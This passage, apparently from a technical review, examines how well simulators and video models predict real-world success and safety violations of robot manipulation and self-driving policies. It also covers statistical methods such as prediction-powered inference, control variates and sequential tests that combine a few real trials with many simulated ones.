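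A video model makes new test scenes easy to create. The researchers used an image-editing model to add unfamiliar toys, change the background or give the robot a new object to handle, then recreated the edited scenes with real props. For their strongest policy, the video model predicted that new objects would lower the success rate most, followed by new backgrounds and then extra toys. The real results broadly matched these predictions, with a Pearson correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. However, the correlation covers only a handful of conditions, and its Fisher confidence interval includes zero with four points, or with five if the unchanged scenes are counted.

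Across five versions of the policy, the predictions were better for new backgrounds and extra toys than for new objects. All five versions did poorly with new objects, so there was little difference between them to predict. The generated videos still showed a possible reason for these failures. The policy often reached for a familiar object instead of the one in the instruction, such as a banana when it was told to put a pink brush in a bowl.

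Video models still handle contact badly, especially with small objects. In one generated rollout, a new object appeared while the gripper was touching something else. The tests were also short, and errors may build up over a task that lasts a minute or more.

Results from other video models vary widely. *PolaRiS* tests Ctrl-World, an openly available video model, in its own real scenes. Ctrl-World's videos often showed made-up events when the arm touched objects, and the model clearly misranked policies, with an MMRV of 0.22. By contrast, RoboWorld's correlation was 0.989. The models, scenes and policies were all different, so the figures don't show which model is better. They do suggest that success with one video model is weak evidence that another will work, particularly in scenes unlike those the other was trained on.

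### Newer policies and other testers

Most of these correlations come from the people who built the simulators. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, published in June 2026, instead compares three existing ones: SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM. The researchers ran five recent vision-language-action models (π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and GR00T N1.7) on nine tabletop tasks. They changed the tasks in four ways and calculated the Spearman correlation between simulated and real scores for each:

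| Change to the task | SIMPLER | VLA-Arena | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting and image sharpness | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Layout of objects | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Wording of instructions | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Unfamiliar objects | not available | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.575 | 0.70 |

SIMPLER's average covers fewer changes, and the researchers couldn't run two of the nine tasks in it. Over the three changes that all the simulators share, VLA-Arena averages 0.60 and REALM still averages 0.70, so covering fewer changes doesn't explain SIMPLER's low score.

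SIMPLER's average Pearson correlation was also about 0.40, far below the 0.924 that Li and colleagues reported. Their result could still be right, because they had carefully matched SIMPLER to two particular robots, while the new real trials used another set-up, called DROID. Their six policies also included a barely trained one, whereas all five in the new comparison were finished models. The lower figure is better evidence of how well SIMPLER works with other robots and policies than of how well it worked originally.

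The real results are noisy too. Each policy has about 45 real rollouts per change, five on each of nine tasks, so its measured success rate has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. The difference between two policies' success rates has a standard error of up to about 10 points.

Noise could explain most of REALM's ranking mistakes, since its average MMRV was only 0.030. Noise is a much less convincing explanation for SIMPLER's results with reworded instructions, where the MMRV was 0.226, meaning that each policy's worst misranking involved a real difference of about 23 points on average.

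If five policies were ranked at random, the Spearman correlation would be 0.70 or higher about 12% of the time. Each entry in the table is therefore weak evidence, and the averages are weaker evidence than they appear because every entry uses the same five policies.

The simulators also differ less if a team only wants to know which policy is best. VLA-Arena and REALM both ranked π0.5 first under all four changes. On the real robot, it came first under three of them and second under the other. SIMPLER ranked the real winner first under two of its three changes. REALM has the best overall record in this study, but a team using VLA-Arena would have chosen the same policy.

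REALM also came closest to predicting which kinds of change would hurt the policies. The study scored the damage from each kind of change on a scale from 0 to 1. Unfamiliar objects scored 1.00 both in REALM and in reality, while new layouts scored 0.64 in REALM and 0.68 in reality. REALM overestimated the effect of reworded instructions, which scored 0.47 in simulation and 0.24 in reality.

### Adapting policies to the simulator

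If unfamiliar simulated images handicap some policies more than others, the simulated ranking will partly reflect how well each policy handles those images. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* tries to remove this handicap by briefly training the policies on demonstrations collected in REALM.

This training raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.70 to 0.875 and halved the MMRV to 0.015. The average error in predicting which changes would hurt fell from 0.110 to 0.041 on a 0-to-1 scale. Higher simulated scores were not the reason for the better predictions, since some policies became worse at stacking cubes in the simulator after the training.

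Extra training on five demonstrations per task improved several measures, and ten gave the best overall agreement. With 20, the ranking was still reasonable, but predictions of which changes would hurt performance were worse than with no extra training. The researchers think the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks and so responded less to changes such as new wording.

*PolaRiS* shows a similar pattern. A few hundred steps of extra training improved the correlation considerably, 1,000 steps gave consistently good results, and much longer training made agreement worse. *PolaRiS* used demonstrations from unrelated scenes, while the REALM experiment used demonstrations from the test tasks. Adding demonstrations of the test tasks to the unrelated ones left agreement roughly the same, so training a policy on the test tasks seems largely unnecessary.

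Heavy training on a simulator can also hide differences in how well policies work in the real world. The same researchers trained their policies for up to 50,000 steps on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark. Nearly all the policies then succeeded there 90% to 95% of the time, but their real-world results ranged from poor to good.

The improvement in REALM may be slightly overstated, because the researchers compared different amounts of training against the same real results. The method also tests an altered copy of the policy, so if a team installs the original on its robot, the simulated score is for a slightly different policy.

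### Why the reported correlations disagree

Published figures from other arm simulators vary just as widely. MolmoSpaces results for picking up objects have a correlation of 0.96 with RoboArena's real trials, and Genie Sim reports 0.97 over 22 combinations of robot and task. On another benchmark, RoboDojo, rank correlations between simulated and real results range from 0.18 to 0.58. These figures alone don't show that RoboDojo's simulator is much worse.

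How much the policies differ may matter more than anything about the simulator. Suppose a simulator's score for each policy is its true success rate plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The expected Pearson correlation depends on how widely the policies' true rates vary and on how precisely the lab measures them:

| Spread of true success rates (standard deviation) | Real rates known exactly | 20 real rollouts per policy |
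|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 10 points | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 5 points | 0.45 | 0.18 |

The last column assumes success rates near 50%. The simulator is equally accurate in every row, so a high correlation measured on a mix of good and bad policies may not hold when developers compare only good ones.

Pooling tasks raises some of the high correlations. Each point in Genie Sim's correlation is a robot on a particular task, so the correlation could be 0.97 even if the simulator were poor at predicting which of two policies does better on the same task. The 0.96 from MolmoSpaces is easier to interpret because it covers only picking. It is also based on many real trials, so noise should have lowered it less than it lowers most of the others.

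How well a simulator predicts real success also depends on the task. Picking up a rigid object often leaves some room for error, while fitting or stacking things requires more precise contact. H2RBench's simulator, for example, made its worst ranking errors on stacking bowls. A high correlation for picking is thus weak evidence that the same simulator can rank policies for plugging in a cable.

Choosing simulator settings, or an amount of extra training, to maximise the correlation with real success rates can make that correlation misleadingly high, as with Kadian and colleagues' retuned settings. Researchers who do this need fresh real trials to check the simulator. Fitting a simulator to recordings of movement doesn't cause this problem, because the recordings contain no information about which policy succeeds more often. Li and colleagues fitted their controller to recordings of arm movements,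 and the soft-object researchers fitted their springs to videos of a person's hands.

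## Does simulation predict how often a robot does something unsafe?

Most correlations reported for robot arms concern task success, which is a poor guide to safety. An arm can deliver the right cup after knocking over two others, or harm nothing but fail to deliver the cup. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored success and safety separately, and compared simulated with real results for both.

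ManiGuard is a set of simulated household tasks for a single robot arm. The researchers fine-tuned three vision-language-action models (π0.5, π0 and GR00T N1.6) on demonstrations of the tasks, then tested them in simulation and on a real arm. In the Clutter task, the arm has to retrieve an object from closely packed tableware. In the Cabinet task, it has to open a drawer without toppling the objects in the drawer's path. Each model attempted each task in the original scene and in changed scenes. In half of the changed-scene rollouts the target object had a new colour, and in the other half the objects had moved. Each of the twelve combinations of model, task and condition, or cells, had 30 simulated and 30 real rollouts.

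### Written rules and a human judge

In simulation, software uses written rules to detect violations. The Clutter rule requires the target and the objects around it to always stay upright and never fall. An object normally counts as toppled if it tilts more than 45°, and as dropped if it ends up within about 5 cm of the floor. Other rules set the order of actions, such as keeping a jar on the table until its lid is closed.

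The software turns each rule into a small state machine, which reads the objects' positions and tilts at every step of the simulation. If the policy breaks the rule, the machine enters a "violated" state and stays there. The rollout continues, so a policy can violate a rule and still complete the task. Violations before the arm has touched anything don't count.

The state machines need exact measurements that only the simulator provides. On the real robot, an operator judged whether each rollout was safe.

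### Success carried over but violation rates did not

Each cell in this table had 30 rollouts in simulation and 30 in reality. A safe success is a completed task with no violation.

| Task and scene | Policy | Safe successes, simulated | Safe successes, real | Violations, simulated | Violations, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, original | π0.5 | 24 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| | π0 | 23 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
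| | GR00T N1.6 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Clutter, changed | π0.5 | 18 | 13 | 0 | 17 |
| | π0 | 15 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Cabinet, original | π0.5 | 12 | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| | π0 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 21 |
| Cabinet, changed | π0.5 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| | π0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 4 |

Across the twelve cells, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for safe success, but only 0.09 for rule violations. Policies broke a rule in 13% of simulated rollouts and 34% of real ones.

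Peng and colleagues conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer, but not how unsafe a policy is. The claim about which policy is safer depends on measuring safety by safe success, which ranked the three policies in the same order in simulation and reality in all four settings. But safe success also depends on competence, which seems to account for most of the agreement. Simulated task success, ignoring violations, correlates at 0.89 with real safe success, so the simulated safety checks added nothing to the prediction. When the policies are ranked by violations alone, their real order in the changed Cabinet scenes is the exact reverse of their simulated order.

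The researchers also found that unsafe behaviour seen in simulation recurred on the robot. For example, GR00T N1.6 sometimes knocked an object over before opening the drawer, both in simulation and on the real robot. This can help an engineer fix the policy, although the evidence is an example rather than a count of matching failures. In Clutter, simulation showed no unsafe behaviour, but the operator recorded 57 violations in 180 real rollouts.

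### How much does the 0.09 prove?

Excluding the six Clutter cells makes little difference to the correlation, which is 0.02 over the other six. The simulated violation rates in the Clutter cells are all exactly zero, and scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything. The zeros were also wrong as predictions, since 180 simulated rollouts without a violation would normally suggest a true rate below about 2%, and the real rate was 32%. The lack of simulated violations wasn't specific to one scene. In the main benchmark, seven policies completed 5,775 simulated Clutter rollouts without a violation. One of these policies failed to retrieve the object 73% of the time in the original scenes, yet never knocked anything over. The simulated tableware may be too hard to topple, or the rules may miss harm that a person would notice.

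Noise from using only 30 rollouts per cell can't explain the result either, since it would lower a perfect simulator's correlation only to about 0.9. The small number of cells is a bigger limitation. Fisher's formula gives a 95% interval of −0.51 to 0.63, which is consistent with a moderate correlation but not with one close to 0.91. The true uncertainty is larger because the cells share three policies and two tasks.

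Separating the original scenes from the changed ones is more revealing:

| Scenes | Simulated violations | Real violations | Correlation over six cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 of 180 (15%) | 33 of 180 (18%) | 0.79 |
| Changed | 19 of 180 (11%) | 90 of 180 (50%) | −0.80 |

Each correlation is based on only six cells, so neither is clearly different from zero. But changing the scene reduced total violations slightly in simulation and nearly tripled them in reality, so a developer who used the simulator to check whether unfamiliar scenes are riskier would have got the wrong answer.

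This could be partly because the physical scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, as Peng and colleagues note. In one example of a Clutter task from the benchmark, the simulated objects move only about 2.5 cm. If the real objects moved further, the real test was harder.

The different judges could also matter, because a person may object to things that the rules allow, such as shoving a glass aside without tipping it, and changed scenes may cause more of them. An operator who was stricter than the rules in every scene would not produce this pattern, since the operator recorded no violations in the 60 original Clutter rollouts by π0.5 and π0, and 37 in the 60 changed ones. Researchers could test this by having people score recordings from both settings without knowing which policy they are watching, and by tracking the real objects so that the 45° rule applies to them too.

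The study therefore gives good evidence that this simulator and these rules did not predict the violations the operator recorded. It is much weaker evidence about simulators in general, because inaccurate physics, mismatched scenes or different standards of harm could each have produced the same low correlation.

### Apparent safety through inaction

On the real robot, GR00T N1.6's violations in Cabinet fell from 21 in the original scene to 4 in the changed ones. It completed the task once in the original scene and three times in the changed ones, so it had not become much more capable. It may have handled the objects more gently, or it may have stopped reaching them, which would also reduce violations because it can't knock over objects it doesn't touch.

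In simulation, Peng and colleagues deal with this by recording whether a policy engages, meaning that any part of the arm touches an object relevant to the task. The violation rate is then a product of two quantities:

$$P(\text{violation}) = P(\text{engaged}) \times P(\text{violation} \mid \text{engaged})$$

The second factor is the violation rate among engaged rollouts only. The table gives simulated results for three models before and after further training on the benchmark's demonstrations, across all six of its task families (SmolVLA is another vision-language-action model):

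| Policy | Engaged | Violations, all rollouts | Violations, engaged rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, before | 41.3% | 22.3% | 54.0% |
| π0.5, after | 83.7% | 17.5% | 20.9% |
| π0, before | 56.3% | 16.7% | 29.6% |
| π0, after | 95.8% | 23.8% | 24.8% |
| SmolVLA, before | 33.0% | 16.8% | 51.2% |
| SmolVLA, after | 88.7% | 37.3% | 42.1% |

All three models became safer with training when only rollouts where the robot touched something are counted. Over all rollouts, π0 and SmolVLA appear more dangerous after training because the trained versions touched objects far more often and so had more chances to do damage. The overall rate also makes untrained SmolVLA look about as safe as trained π0.5, although untrained SmolVLA broke a rule in half of the rollouts where it touched something.

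Both rates are useful. Someone sharing a kitchen with the robot cares about total damage, while someone choosing a policy to develop further needs to know how it behaves once it acts. The engaged rate can mislead too, because a timid policy may touch objects only in easy scenes or only by accident, so its rate covers a different mix of situations than a more active policy's.

The hardware results don't include engagement, so nobody can calculate the engaged rate for the real robot. Completed tasks allow a partial check, because the arm has to touch an object to retrieve it. In Clutter, the policies completed 98 of 180 simulated rollouts and 99 of 180 real ones. None of the simulated successes involved a violation, but 30 of the real ones did. So inaction doesn't explain why the simulated Clutter results look so safe.

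### Simulated failures on a test track

Developers of self-driving cars also use simulation to look for dangerous behaviour. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways simulation can mislead developers. A false alarm is a failure that happens in simulation but not in reality, and false confidence results when the simulator fails to expose a real failure. Of the 235 studies they surveyed, 132 directly compared simulated with real data, but many of those comparisons concern sensors or traffic rather than whether the car is judged safe.

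*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared whether runs were judged safe or unsafe in simulation and in the real world. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. They simulated 1,294 combinations and counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. About 2% of the simulated runs were unsafe.

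They then chose seven combinations to repeat with a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a test track modelled in detail in the simulator. In simulation, two had been unsafe, three marginally safe and two comfortably safe.

| Verdict in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) | 3 |
| Safe, including marginal cases | 15 | 1 | 14 (93.3%) |

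One of the five confirmed failures was a collision. The simulator was useful for choosing track tests, because random combinations would mostly have produced uneventful runs. Its predictions for individual runs were less reliable. In the one unsafe track run that had been safe in simulation, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. An operator started the dummy by hand after a countdown, so some of the differences may come from timing rather than the simulator.

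These figures don't show how often the car would be unsafe at such a junction. Let $s$ be the share of cases that are unsafe in simulation, $a$ the share of those that are also unsafe in reality, and $b$ the share of simulated-safe cases that turn out unsafe. The real rate is

$$q = s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

With $s = 0.02$, $a = 5/8$ and $b = 1/15$, the two terms are 1.3% and 6.5%. The real rate $q$ would then be 7.8%, about four times the simulated rate, and most of it would come from cases the simulator had passed. This is an illustration, not an estimate for the car, because the researchers picked the cases by hand and deliberately included marginal ones. Even if they had sampled at random, one failure in 15 runs is compatible with a $b$ from 0.2% to 32%, which puts $q$ between roughly 1% and 33%. Repeating more of the simulated failures would measure $a$ more precisely but barely narrow that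 range.

### A plausible rate with the wrong failures

A later study, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025), shows the opposite problem. The researchers drove a small model car around indoor tracks and repeated the runs in simulation. One driving system was a single neural network that turned camera images into steering commands, and the other had separate modules for detecting obstacles, planning and control. A run failed if the car left its lane or hit an obstacle. The researchers also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives on the real track while software inserts virtual objects into its sensor data.

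| Driving system and track | Simulated failures | Mixed-reality failures | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, obstacles on or just after a bend | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Separate modules, same obstacles | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Single network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The other three combinations | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

In total, the car failed in 5 of 29 simulated runs (17%) and 7 of 29 real ones (24%). Every simulated failure was a false alarm and the simulator missed every real failure, even though the overall rates look reasonably close.

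For the modular system, the researchers traced the failures that simulation missed to perception. When they gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs. The simulated sensor had too few flaws to cause the same mistakes. Mixed reality kept the real sensor's flaws and matched the real failure counts throughout. This is promising, but the evidence is a handful of runs with one model car.

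### Two kinds of validation

A lab therefore needs to validate separately whether a simulator finds real failures and whether it estimates their rate correctly. To check the first, the lab can repeat the simulated failures on the robot and count how many recur. It also needs to look for real failures the simulator never produced, like those in Clutter. Even one confirmed failure can be valuable, because engineers can work on fixing it.

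Validating a predicted rate of unsafe behaviour requires real trials in situations sampled roughly as often as the robot will meet them, including many that the simulator predicts will be safe. The simulated and real trials need the same definition of harm, and the results should include how often each policy engaged. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) proposes modelling the probability of failure in each scenario as a basis for safety claims about self-driving cars. For software agents, the effect of a safeguard is a difference between two rates of harm, so showing that a sandbox finds real failures would not be enough to establish it.

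Confirming that a failure rate is low takes many track runs. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of cases that are safe in simulation are unsafe in reality, a lab would need about 300 track runs without a failure. In Fremont and colleagues' tests, about eight people spent half a day on roughly 25 runs, after another half-day of setting up. At that pace, 300 runs would take about twelve half-days of driving for one manoeuvre at one junction.

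## How can a few real trials correct many simulated ones?

A lab estimating a policy's real success rate usually has a few trustworthy real results and many doubtful simulated ones. It can combine them by running some trials both in simulation and in the real world. Two closely related statistical methods, prediction-powered inference and control variates, average the many simulated trials and use the few paired trials to estimate how far off that average is.

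Suppose a policy for a robot arm succeeds in 80% of 5,000 simulated trials (the numbers are invented). A lab then draws 50 more starting positions and runs each one both in simulation and on the robot. The policy succeeds in 39 of these simulated trials (78%) and 30 of the real ones (60%). The simulated success rate was 18 points too high on these 50 positions, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 18 = 62%. This is slightly above the 60% from the real trials alone because the 50 positions were a little harder in simulation than the original 5,000.

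Let $y_i$ be the real outcome of paired trial $i$ (1 for success, 0 for failure), $x_i$ its simulated outcome, and $x'_j$ the outcome of further simulated trial $j$. With $n$ pairs and $k$ further simulated trials, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} x'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - x_i)$$

Over many repetitions, the first term averages to the simulator's mean, $\mathbb{E}[x]$, and the second to $\mathbb{E}[y]-\mathbb{E}[x]$, so their sum averages to $\mathbb{E}[y]$, the true real success rate. If a change to the simulator raised every score by 10 points, the first term would rise by 10 points and the second would fall by the same amount, leaving the sum unchanged. The bias can differ between starting positions, as long as the pairs and the further trials come from the same mix of positions.

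Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023 for data in which a machine-learning model's predictions far outnumber careful human labels. They applied it to classifying galaxies, for example, where people had labelled only a few of the images. In robotics, simulated trials serve as the predictions and real trials as the labels.

### How much uncertainty the simulation removes

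The variance of the corrected estimate has one part for each term:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y-x)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{k}$$

Real trials alone would give a variance of $\mathrm{Var}(y)/n$. With many simulated trials, the second part is tiny, so the correction helps only if the differences $y-x$ vary less than the real outcomes do. If real and simulated outcomes have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$, then $\mathrm{Var}(y-x) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, which is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only when $\rho$ is above 0.5. Below that, the lab would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulator.

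Control variates avoid this problem by giving the simulator a weight, $\beta$:

$$\hat\mu_\beta = \bar y + \beta\,(\bar x' - \bar x)$$

Here the bars mark averages. A weight of 1 gives the earlier estimate, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best weight for robot testing. The variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_y^2 - 2\beta\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y + \beta^2\sigma_x^2\right) + \frac{\beta^2\sigma_x^2}{k}$$

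Setting its derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives

$$\beta^* = \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho\,\frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_x}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_{\beta^*}) = \frac{\sigma_y^2}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

With the 50 pairs, 5,000 further simulated trials, equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, the bracket is $1 - 0.990 \times 0.64 = 0.366$, so the variance falls to about 37% of what the real trials alone would give. Matching that without simulation would take about 137 real trials ($50/0.366$), which is called the effective sample size. For a policy that succeeds about half the time, the 95% interval narrows from about ±14 percentage points to ±8.

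The gain depends heavily on the correlation. The table shows how many real trials would be as precise as the 50 pairs plus simulation, rounded up:

| Correlation between paired outcomes | With a weight of 1 | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 36 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 67 |
| 0.8 | 122 | 137 |
| 0.95 | 455 | 470 |

The lab also has to estimate the correlation. If it measures 0.8 from 50 pairs, Fisher's formula gives an interval of about 0.67 to 0.88, so the combined estimate could be as precise as one from 90 to 220 real trials.

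Adding more simulated trials soon stops helping. In the worked example, an unlimited number of them would raise the effective sample size only from 137 to 139. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, criticise existing methods because their gains do not grow in proportion to the amount of simulation. Their alternative uses simulation to decide how much weight each real trial gets. This weighting can introduce bias, and it beats a plain average of the real trials only if the variance it removes exceeds the square of that bias.

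### Outcomes have to match trial by trial

The correlation in these formulas is between the simulated and real outcomes of individual trials by one policy. The SRCC instead measures the correlation between several policies' average scores in simulation and their average scores in reality, and it can be high even when the trial-by-trial correlation is zero.

A simulator can give every policy exactly the right success rate, which makes it excellent for ranking policies, and the correction may still not save any real trials. Suppose a policy succeeds half the time from any starting position, purely by chance, both in simulation and in reality. The result of a simulated trial then doesn't help predict the result of the real trial from the same position, so the pairs agree only half the time and their correlation is zero. At these success rates, a correlation of 0.8 would require 90% of the pairs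 to agree.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tests a video model on six policies, with 90 matched sessions each, and reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates. That correlation is calculated from six pairs of averages, one per policy. To work out how many real trials the video model could save, a lab would need the correlation over the 90 sessions within each policy.

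Simulated and real outcomes correlate from trial to trial when the same situations are harder in both. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time from half the starting positions and 10% of the time from the rest, and the simulator reproduces these rates exactly. With one simulated rollout per position, the correlation is only 0.64, because both outcomes are partly luck. Averaging many simulated rollouts from each position raises it to 0.80 without using any more robot time.

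### Savings on a robot arm

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They gathered about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single image. The additional simulated trials used up to about 2,100 objects from an existing collection. They tested how well a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate handled other objects. They also tested π0, which they had trained further on seven objects. To raise the correlation between simulated and real results, they averaged the simulated results over 20 positions close to each real starting position and used the same random seed in simulation as in the real trials.

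The scores gave partial credit for steps such as grasping. Each estimate used 60 pairs:

| Policy and test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest position | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

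In the last row, π0's real scores averaged 0.98, so there was almost no variation for the simulator to predict. The differences between real and simulated scores varied twice as much as the real scores did, so including the simulated scores could only add noise.

The savings in the first row are smaller than the variances suggest. Halving the variance should narrow an interval by nearly 30%, but the tomato policy's interval narrowed by only 14%, from 0.187 to 0.160. Badithela and colleagues use intervals that are valid for any number of trials and any distribution of scores between 0 and 1. Combining real and simulated scores widens the range of values these intervals must allow for, which probably explains much of the shortfall.

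They chose this caution because the control-variate intervals in *Sim2Val* can be too narrow when there are few paired real and simulated trials. A lab estimates both the simulator's weight and the remaining variance from the same small sample, so it may trust the simulator too much. In tests on artificial data with a known mean, these intervals missed the mean too often as the amount of simulated data grew.

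A weakness of the experiment is that the paired objects and the further simulated ones came from different collections. In the second row, π0's simulated score averaged 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the further ones. The method treats such a gap as chance in which objects were paired, so it lowers the estimate from the real average of about 0.83 to about 0.78. But the further objects may be harder, in which case 0.78 is too low for objects like the 120 real ones, and more simulation would not fix it. The researchers acknowledge that an ideal test would draw both sets from one large collection of real objects with matching 3D models, which does not yet exist.

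### Savings for a car and a walking robot

Luo and colleagues report a much larger reduction in the real trials needed for self-driving cars. They estimated the average distance to the nearest other vehicle using 138 recorded drives through intersections, simulated reconstructions of the same scenes, and 781 further simulated drives. Simulated and real distances had a correlation of 0.995, and the variance of the estimate was 83% lower than with the recorded drives alone. Matching this result without simulation would have taken 807 real drives.

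This correlation is far higher than any in the robot-arm experiment, probably because the recording already fixes where most of the other traffic was. It is weak evidence of how well the simulator would predict a collision. More simulated drives would have helped here, because 781 additional ones are not many compared with 138 pairs. According to the formula, unlimited simulated drives would leave only 1% of the variance instead of 17%.

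The same method barely helped with a four-legged robot. The researchers measured how closely the robot followed commanded speeds over two seconds, in 200 paired trials and 400 further simulated ones. The correlation between simulated and real errors was 0.07, and the variance of the estimate fell by 0.3%. They then trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. Training it on 50 pairs raised the correlation to 0.62, but those pairs could no longer be used for the estimate.

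Luo and colleagues write that they would have needed 38% more real tests to reach the improved precision without simulation. That calculation leaves out the pairs used to train their model. The variances they report differ by only about 6%, which is equivalent to about 6% more real tests. Training such a model makes more sense when a lab can use data it already has from other situations, as Luo and colleagues did in a separate driving experiment.

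### Later versions of the method

Exact pairs of real and simulated trials are often impossible to collect, for example when nobody can measure exactly where the real blocks are. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) replace the paired simulation with a model that predicts the outcome from the starting scene. To test it on stacking blocks, they trained the model on 5,000 simulated rollouts and then on 100 real ones. They also photographed 200 real block arrangements without running the robot. They used the model's average prediction for those photographs in place of the simulated average, then corrected it with the real rollouts. For each rollout's correction, they used a version of the model not trained on that rollout.

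Adding simulated rollouts from a different policy still reduced the variance compared with using the 100 real rollouts alone. In a driving test, using records from five earlier versions of a policy to help estimate the performance of a sixth cut the variance by 38.4%. However, that test used a computationally demanding simulation in place of the real world.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which introduces a robot test framework called MetaFine, checked prediction-powered inference against a large real sample. Two policies had to grasp a model of the letter E. For each policy, the researchers ran 1,000 simulated rollouts and three separate sets of 20 pairs, then compared the estimates with the result of 300 real rollouts:

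| Policy | Three estimates from 20 real rollouts | Three corrected estimates | 300 real rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
| π0 | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60.3% |

The corrected estimates are closer together, and the worst error for π0.5 fell from 10 points to 6. But three sets are too few to measure the gain. The corrected estimates for π0.5 have a standard deviation of 2.6 points, whereas 20 real rollouts at 65% success should give about 11. Some of the agreement is probably luck, because a reduction that large would reliably occur only if the paired outcomes had a correlation of about 0.98.

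### Stopping once one policy is clearly better

A lab that only needs to choose between two policies can also save real trials by not fixing their number in advance. Telling a policy that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 30% of the time takes roughly 12 trials of each, if the lab wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Telling 60% from 50% takes roughly 385 of each. Since the lab doesn't know the size of the difference before testing, any fixed number of trials is likely to be too many or too few.

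If a lab checks results as they arrive and stops when one policy looks better, an ordinary test will produce too many false positives. For example, if two policies are equally good and the lab runs a test at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, it will wrongly declare a difference about 14% of the time. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, note that adding trials to an inconclusive fixed-size test causes the same problem.

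Their sequential test lets a lab check the results repeatedly. The lab first chooses an acceptable error rate and a maximum number of trials. After each new trial of both policies, it compares the successes so far with the test's thresholds, then either declares one policy better or runs another trial. If it reaches the maximum without enough evidence, it makes no decision. The thresholds keep the total chance of a false declaration, over all the checks, below the chosen rate. The test needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods, with the largest reductions in close comparisons.

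That test handles only success or failure. A different 2026 paper, also titled *Beyond Binary Success*, extends sequential comparison to scores with partial credit and reports needing up to 50% fewer hardware trials. *AnyRank* (2026) ranks more than two policies, which requires a further correction because each extra comparison adds a chance of a false result.

Sequential tests are more reliable for deciding which policy is better than for estimating how much better it is. A test that stops when one policy is far enough ahead tends to stop when luck has exaggerated the lead. A lab that also needs to know the size of the improvement can get a better estimate by running new trials after the decision, or by using a method designed for early stopping.

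### When the correction fails

The paired trials have to represent the conditions the estimate covers. Suppose a simulator overstates success by 10 percentage points in daylight and 40 at night, and the robot will do half its work in each, so the average overstatement is 25 points. A lab that runs its paired trials only in daylight will subtract 10, leaving the estimate 15 points too high, however many pairs it collects. Luo and colleagues warn in *Sim2Val* that real test data often over-represent interesting or safety-critical situations. MetaFine's rules guard against selective testing by having the platform choose the paired positions at random.

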